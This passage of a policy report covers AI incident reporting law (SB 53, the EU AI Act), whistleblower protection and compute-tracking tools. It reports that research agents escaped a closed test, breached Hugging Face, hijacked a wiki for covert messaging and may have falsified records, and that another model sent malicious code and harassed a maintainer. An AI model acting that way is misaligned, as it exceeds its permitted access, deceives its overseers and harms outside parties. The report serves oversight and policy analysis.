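The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better because the test was meant to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. The agents' first messages, in May, came during training, not an evaluation.

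Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass casualties. The breach might still meet it, since SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control. But the statute doesn't define a material increase, so a company that prefers not to report can reasonably say there wasn't one.

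The four clauses might also not apply because they cover only models above the law's compute threshold. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders don't know whether either model exceeds the threshold.

Cal OES's conclusion was therefore defensible, though it could have reached a different one. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August, but the evidence about falsified records did not come out until 26 August. The developer, which alone holds most of the evidence, has to decide whether an event qualifies. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the definition requires a company to already have the information that reporting is supposed to produce.

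A shorter deadline would not have helped, but extending SB 53 to near misses, including unauthorised internet access by a model in training, might have. If OpenAI's team recognised the problem by 31 May, a report would then have been due by 15 June, almost four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The state might not have acted on the report, but the duty to file it would have forced somebody at OpenAI to work out what the team had seen.

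State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 probably came closer to covering it than SB 53 does, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But it also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

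### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act because Article 2(8) exempts pre-market testing.

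GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the attack may matter a great deal because Sol was already on the market, so OpenAI had reporting duties for at least one of the models involved. If only the internal research model had taken part, the company could have argued that it had no such duties. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

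OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a European Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the incident. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

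The record is less clear for a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. Euractiv says the company didn't report this either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming that it did. Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it promptly or only after the press found out.

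The EU AI Office judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough about their incidents and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A short initial notice can be useful if the authority receiving it can ask follow-up questions.

### What the outside investigators could examine

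The best public account of the agents' behaviour comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August and depended on the company's permission throughout.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first messages and the internet access in May, as well as the later takeover of part of OpenAI's systems. In practice, the investigators concentrated on the last week of the period.

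They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to examine. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked them to add, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

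The alert that staff dismissed on 27 June falls within the 18-day window, but the investigators had agreed not to assess how OpenAI responded to it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

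The amount of evidence also caused problems. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their checks suggest that the transcripts covered more than 90% of the relevant activity in the main week, so the broad account of what the agents did is probably sound. But that account includes little about what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done.

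### Other incidents in 2026

On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. KQED reports that this model had escaped from a closed test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed that its systems had done something similar. Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

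In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute had an incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent.

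This was deception, and Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". But the model deceived a stranger, and SB 53's deception clause covers only deception of the developer. The developer also wasn't running the test. A law that requires only developers to report could miss incidents that happen while someone else is using the model, unless that party tells the developer or goes public.

### Seven proposals from GovAI

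In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI responded to these gaps with seven recommendations. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, proposes that governments should:

1. require developers to report near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
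4. make it easier to identify whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these measures match things that went wrong at OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out, a problem that better attribution would address. A rule on preserving data might have saved the messages that OpenAI's security team accidentally erased in early July. The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't record them.

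Extending incident reporting to near misses and work in training would do the most to reveal unreviewed research. Requiring reports only after an injury makes sense for a product whose dangers people already understand. But early, harmless cases of a new AI behaviour are often the most useful, because they may show what could go wrong while there is still time to prevent it.

In an independent investigation, the investigator would decide what to examine, rather than the company. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and can compel evidence. The airline can't restrict the investigation to an 18-day window or rule out questions about its management. The board's recommendations aren't binding, so a similar body for AI wouldn't need the power to punish anyone, but it would need technical staff who can read millions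 of words of agent transcripts. Few governments have many such staff.

### Would wider reporting flood regulators?

Critics of broad reporting rules worry that officials would receive so many trivial reports that they would miss the important ones. This has happened in American finance, where banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and critics have long complained that firms file many of them just to protect themselves. AI models misbehave often enough to create the same problem. OpenAI says that most cheating by its models is simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, so a rule that counted every shortcut as a near miss would be useless.

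The number of reports depends largely on what counts as one incident. A week of testing would have produced 1,200 reports if each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had been a separate near miss, but only one if the law grouped events with a common cause. The small number of companies also limits the volume of reports, because only a handful of developers train frontier models, while many thousands of financial firms file reports on their customers.

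A workable rule could require a report whenever a model gets past a limit on its access, for example by reaching the internet from a closed environment or by using credentials that nobody gave it. This rule would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in late May, but it would not cover a model that cheats within its own task. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. They also suggest letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic reports. OpenAI now sorts its own alerts by severity. For the most serious ones, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company that can sort its alerts this quickly can probably work out which ones to report.

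Aviation shows that regulators can learn from a large number of near misses. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days. This waiver is close to the safe harbour that GovAI wants to try. It may work less well for AI companies, because a pilot who reports a mistake risks losing their licence, while a lab could use a safe harbour to escape the consequences of a reckless test. The aviation regulator deals with this by excluding crimes and accidents.

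Companies can only report what they notice. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If a near-miss rule doesn't require monitoring, a company can avoid having to report near misses by monitoring less.

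### Who can speak up, and to whom

Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the unauthorised internet access in May, so one of them could have told the authorities long before the company did. It is less clear whether the law would have protected that person.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

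An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This helps the employee, because only the company knows all its reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

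SB 53's whistleblower protections set a high bar for danger. To be protected, a safety researcher who saw agents reach the internet in May would have had to connect this to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, or show that OpenAI had violated the law, perhaps by breaking its own safety framework. An engineer who repaired the package service in July might not count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would help that engineer more. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior, and breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime. But it doesn't help much when employees report research that is dangerous but legal.

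Other places have broader rules. New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors and former employees, and protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it wouldn't be catastrophic. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and lets them go public in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities fail to act in time. National courts enforce it, though, so a researcher whose employer is in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

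Financial pressure can also weaken legal protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers meant that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to promise in writing not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them. To someone whose shares are worth millions of dollars, the chance to recover lost wages and legal fees after a long court case may seem like little protection.

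### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

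The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to act, since evaluators get access on agreed terms and an employee might exceed those terms. The researchers could also be right that the company used a vague rule against people who had become inconvenient, and both accounts could be partly true.

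SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their own account is accurate. As safety researchers, they may well have been covered employees, but the law protects disclosures only to public authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. A researcher who told the attorney general about a serious danger would have a much stronger claim than one who told METR, although METR is far better equipped to assess the danger. Legislators could add independent evaluators to the list of protected recipients, perhaps only those already working with the company under a confidentiality agreement. That would protect useful conversations without giving employees a general licence to share trade secrets.

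No federal statute appears to have been written for AI whistleblowers. Existing federal laws protect people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, and a dangerous training run may involve none of these offences. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and could win their jobs back with double back pay. The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and superiors within the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators.

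## Compute reporting and the detection of undeclared training

Incident reports and whistleblowing both depend on someone inside the lab choosing to speak. A government could also find undeclared training through the traces a large run leaves with outsiders, such as the company that made the chips, the utility that delivers the electricity and, often, the cloud company that owns the building.

### Why regulators look at compute

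*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the engineering behind such proposals and explains why so many start with compute. A large training run needs buildings and power that outsiders can detect. Governments can use export controls to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Officials can also count compute more easily than data or ideas.

The chip supply chain is also narrow. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. Taiwan's TSMC dominated the most advanced production, and Samsung and Intel were its only rivals.

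A short calculation shows how much hardware a frontier run takes. The time in seconds is

t = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the training compute, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. With 100,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes

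10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days. Either way, the developer needs about 2.9 million chip-days, a chip-day being one chip running for one day. Chips that are twice as fast would halve that number.

Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. The larger cluster then needs 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and is hard to hide. The smaller one is less conspicuous because it needs 14 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres and factories also use. The slower run is no cheaper to power, since both consume the same electricity in total. The developer also has to wait almost ten months, and its rivals may have advanced further by then.

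### The American reporting scheme of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from both developers and the owners of large computing clusters. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), a developer had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The developer had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-team tests.

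The owner of a computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power if its theoretical peak was at least 10^20 operations a second. This applied only to machines in a single data centre, connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. The owner of a 90,000-chip cluster would not have had to report it, although it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 32 days. The developer would still have had to report the run itself.

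Officials could compare reports of computing clusters with reports of training runs. A cluster big enough for a frontier run, but with no matching declared run, would have given them reason to inquire.

The Commerce Department began in January 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), that would make the reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would report any covered run or cluster it planned for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company whose covered work ended would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing.

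The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several linked buildings could count. It also defined "company" broadly enough to include universities.

The scheme would have taken companies little time. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, or about eight weeks of one person's work per company if there were 15. But with so few companies reporting, the reports would have revealed little at first. The department acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all" models then in use.

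Commerce's authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president inspect a company's records and premises as well as demand reports. The proposed rule included no inspections and relied on companies' own reports. Ansari concludes that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable, but that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead.

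President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The quarterly rule never got past the proposal stage, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*.

A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by declining to ask. The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the Commerce Department as processing the responses. The proposal also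 rests on an order from the end of Trump's first term, so the department could probably revive the proposed identity checks without a new order.

### What governments require now

Of the three jurisdictions, only the European Union has a duty that a training run itself triggers. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The AI Act puts no matching duty on the owners of the chips. Separate EU energy rules require operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their electricity use, but not what they compute.

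US federal law imposes no general duty to report a training run or a computing cluster, though export law comes closest. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes a May 2025 policy under which a company that knows its chips will be used to train AI models may need an export licence or face penalties. This policy covers exports and transfers abroad, so it wouldn't reveal a run by an American lab in Texas. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department also drafted a rule requiring permits for chip exports to anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026.

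California's SB 53 covers developers based on their training compute but doesn't require them to report that compute or announce that a run has begun. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. China's rules on generative AI services have no compute threshold.

An American lab can start a training run of 10^26 or even 10^27 operations without telling any authority. Little training in the United States counts as undeclared, because labs have almost no duty to declare it. Detection tools would be useful mainly after a government had created a duty to report.

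Europe requires developers to report training compute but has no independent way to check compliance. Ansari finds that the European and former American schemes both relied on developers' own figures, and that neither had a technical way to verify them or to confirm that a company had disclosed every training run.

### Know-your-customer checks on compute providers

A compute provider is a company that owns AI chips and rents their use to others, such as Amazon, Microsoft or the specialist firm CoreWeave. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make these companies establish who their large customers are and report the high-risk ones, much as banks do. Their plan has four parts:

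1. The government sets a compute threshold that captures high-risk development and changes over time.
2. It tells providers what records to keep and whom to report.
3. It builds the capacity to design the scheme with industry and enforce it.
4. It works with other countries so that they adopt similar rules.

A provider would ask a large customer for its identity, its ultimate owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work. It would then add up the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached the threshold. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a halfway warning would come at about 35 million. The provider would not need to read the customer's code or data.

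Providers already hold most of this information because they need it for billing and catching fraud. Their records show the type and number of chips, how the chips were connected, how long the customer used them and how much power they drew. Heim and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, rate collecting these records as highly feasible.

Chip-hours don't show what the chips did. A customer might use 35 million of them to train a model, answer its users' questions or simulate the climate. Software can help tell these uses apart, because training has a recognisable pattern of power, network and memory use. One set of classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only in a cooperative setting. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

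Even a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other workloads. It flags 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 workloads, so more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. That error rate would be tolerable if each alert led to a phone call, but not if it led to a suspended account.

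A provider also sees only its customers' use of its own chips, so a company that rents from several providers may stay below the reporting threshold at each one. Banks face the same problem when a client splits a large deposit into small ones, and they deal with it partly by sharing information. Compute providers would need to do the same, probably through a government office, since they compete with one another and their customers expect confidentiality.

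The largest gap is that companies with their own data centres have no provider to check on them. Google trains its Gemini models mainly on chips it designed itself, in buildings it owns. Meta and xAI have also built large data centres. A know-your-customer rule could therefore cover a start-up that rents a few thousand chips but not some of the world's biggest AI developers. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by requiring anyone who possessed a large cluster to report it, whether or not they had customers.

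Even when a developer uses a cloud provider, the provider may not be neutral. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A provider that owns part of its customer has a reason to interpret the reporting rules narrowly.

These checks would be most useful for finding an unknown customer, such as a shell company renting enough chips for a frontier run. They would add little about well-known labs, since a regulator can ask those labs about their plans directly. An unknown customer could still move to a provider in a country without such rules, which is why Egan and Heim include international alignment in their plan. The loss of privacy would be moderate. Providers would hold more personal information about their customers' owners and staff, and passing it to governments could conflict with European data protection law.

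### Comparing the detection tools

Officials need other tools to find a run that neither the developer nor a provider has reported. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a scale from usable today to speculative. The ones officials could use now are mostly records, export controls and inspections. Mechanisms that could prove what a chip has computed still need years of development, although an international treaty would depend most on them. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari warns that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

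Researchers have measured hardly any false-alarm rates, so the table lists likely sources of error.

| Tool | What it can detect | Maturity | Likely false alarms | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records and customer checks | Who rents large amounts of compute | Records exist now; a reporting scheme is near-term | Large jobs that aren't training | Moderate: identities and usage |
| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Near-term | Clerical errors, unrecorded resales, scrapped chips | Moderate: ownership and capacity |
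| Location checks | Whether a chip is near its declared site | Near-term in software | Slow networks, disconnected chips | Low to moderate: approximate location |
| Power and satellite data | Large data centres | Usable now for large sites | Other heavy computing | Low |
| On-site inspection | Chips, wiring and hidden rooms | Usable now | Few, though inspectors can misread equipment | High: trade secrets |
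| Hardware that attests to its workload | What a participating chip ran | Needs years of development | Faulty or replaced parts | Low if the design works |

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and records every owner from manufacture to disposal. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. An overseer could use a registry to see which companies have enough chips for a large training run, including those that own their data centres. Because so few factories make these chips, officials could record new ones at the factory.

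Adding chips that companies have already sold would be much harder, and the whereabouts of some are unknown. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by researchers at a Georgetown University policy centre, calls it "indisputable" that smugglers divert AI chips to places such as China, but says nobody knows the exact volume. Epoch AI has tried to estimate it in two independent ways, from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and from the market for smuggled chips inside China. The two ranges overlap substantially, which is reassuring, but both depend on corrections for unreported cases.

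Location checks test whether a chip is still where the registry puts it. Satellite navigation doesn't work well for this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light instead. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the exchange takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

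d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. An answer within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If the delay is 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, but a congested network could also delay a nearby chip's answer by that much. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is close to a landmark but can't prove that it has moved. Investigators would have to treat slow or missing answers as leads.

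Estimates of the cost of verifying chip locations vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a different IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both sums are small compared with the value of the chips.

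In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the chip-tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes this from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, which Transformer reports, is better evidence that the basic method works.

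Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest firms would bear the costs and deal with false positives while smugglers adapted, and that tracking could create new security weaknesses. CSET is more favourable to tracking but also thinks advocates have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It prefers combining signals from chips with physical inspections to follow up leads, and wants a certified third party to run the servers.

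Congress has been negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. In early December 2026 the House version included it, and Congress seemed likely to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips, which could be a location signal or periodic audits at the buyer's site.

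Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a site could prepare for them. The quoted requirement also covers only chips that are exported or already abroad, which is a bigger limitation for oversight of research. It could help show that chips in Malaysia had gone missing, but it wouldn't apply to chips an American lab keeps in the United States.

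### Power, heat and satellite images

Electricity companies already meter large sites, so a regulator could find most big data centres without new technology. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests following news and social media for signs of construction and using data centre suppliers' records, because a large site needs many specialised components besides chips.

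These methods work best for very large sites. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, too little to stand out in an industrial area. The cluster of 100,000 chips would use more than 900 times as much power.

Power data also can't show what a site is used for, because training a model, forecasting the weather and simulating molecules all take steady, heavy power. Ansari found no published study of how often other computing would be misidentified as AI training, and argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on power monitoring. Until they have them, a power reading could justify questioning a site's owner but would hardly justify a penalty.

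Reporting a monthly total for a building intrudes little on privacy, since it reveals little about the people or methods inside. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a Senate bill by Bernie Sanders under which the Energy Department would publish each AI data centre's energy and water use. congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* adds that the reports would be quarterly and that the department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the figures. The bill is mainly meant to halt construction, but its reporting provisions would work just as well without the moratorium. The bill's summary shows no progress since Sanders introduced it in March 2026.

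### Inspecting the building

An inspector can count chips, see how they are wired together and compare both with what the owner declared. The wiring matters because training needs fast links between chips, while many other jobs don't. Inspectors can also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends both measures and points out that data centres already have security cameras.

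Ansari rates inspection as usable today, since it needs trained people more than new technology. But inspection doesn't provide continuous monitoring, and inspectors can't tell from the hardware what it computed before their visit. For that they need logs, which the company controls. More thorough inspections, which would include taking sample chips apart and looking for active deception, are not yet practical.

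Inspection is also the most intrusive of these tools. Inspectors can learn about a lab's network design, cooling and capacity, which is information valuable to its rivals. Where the lab rents space in a shared building, they may also see equipment that belongs to companies unconnected to AI. Rules on confidentiality and on which rooms inspectors may enter would reduce the intrusion, but each room they can't enter would make the inspection less effective.

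### Hardware that attests to its own work

Some chips can already produce a signed report on the software they are running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, and the chip checks at start-up that its software is genuine. It then uses the key to sign a report that an outsider can verify. In principle, a developer could use these reports to prove that it kept a training run below a compute limit or ran a particular safety test, without handing over the model or the data.

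Nvidia's H100 has these features, but Nvidia built them to protect cloud customers from one another. According to the sources Ansari reviewed, they work on single chips and not yet on the large groups that frontier training needs, although Nvidia has suggested adding such support. They also don't protect against someone with physical access to the chip, which an overseer checking a lab has to consider because the lab owns the hardware.

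An inspector can also check the training itself. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks a short stretch, repeats it on a computer both sides trust, and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. Because the inspector repeats only a sample, the check takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original run. Researchers have not yet shown that such protocols are both secure and efficient at frontier scale.

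The most ambitious design, FlexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip, inside a case that destroys its secret keys if anybody opens it. The processor could count operations and stop the chip from running past a limit. Nobody has published a working prototype of such metering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop it, and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. A project that began now would therefore take five and a half to eight years, and be ready between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

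Ansari thinks governments may lose their chance to impose such designs between about 2032 and 2036, as chip production spreads to more countries and training depends less on concentrated hardware. If these rough dates are about right, governments have little time to act.

The hardware wouldn't have to be unbreakable. A commercial firm will usually comply if cheating costs more than following the rules. A government with its own chip laboratories could defeat individual chips, but tampering with thousands would be slow and would probably leave marks that inspectors could find. Nuclear seals work on the same principle, since they show tampering without preventing it.

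Attestation devices reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges, and better engineering can't close this gap. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests checking that every publicly available model matches one of the verified runs. If a model didn't match, somebody must have trained it elsewhere. But this check would miss a model that a lab kept for its own research.

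### Checking an agreement between countries

Governments that agreed to limit AI development could not threaten one another with fines or obtain search warrants, as a domestic regulator can, and each would suspect the others of cheating. Researchers have worked on this problem a good deal since 2025, although no such agreement exists yet.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, so that a country would have to defeat several independent checks to hide a large project. Satellite images might reveal a suspicious building, supplier records might show who equipped it, and an inspection could determine what it was. If the checks fail independently, none has to be reliable on its own. Three such checks, each with a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, would together find it 87.5% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and a government that prepared carefully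 could probably weaken several checks at once.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more doubtful about exempting data centres below a set size from inspection. An exemption would save inspectors a great deal of work, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a capable model needs, and new methods let distant sites train together. The paper concludes that even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips may be hard to exempt. An agreement would then have to cover many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier research.

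The same paper discusses limits on the speed of connections between chips, which could let a data centre serve users but not train large models. It describes the idea as promising because such limits seem harder to fake than other measures and could probably use existing technology, but it also lists many drawbacks. Ansari is more sceptical and cites research in which large models were trained with a hundredth of the usual connection speed.

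Advocates often compare such an agreement to nuclear arms control. Both depend on scarce materials from a few suppliers, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with material accounting, cameras and surprise visits. However, chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect. Someone can also copy a trained model onto ordinary disks, so finding the chips after a training run may be too late.

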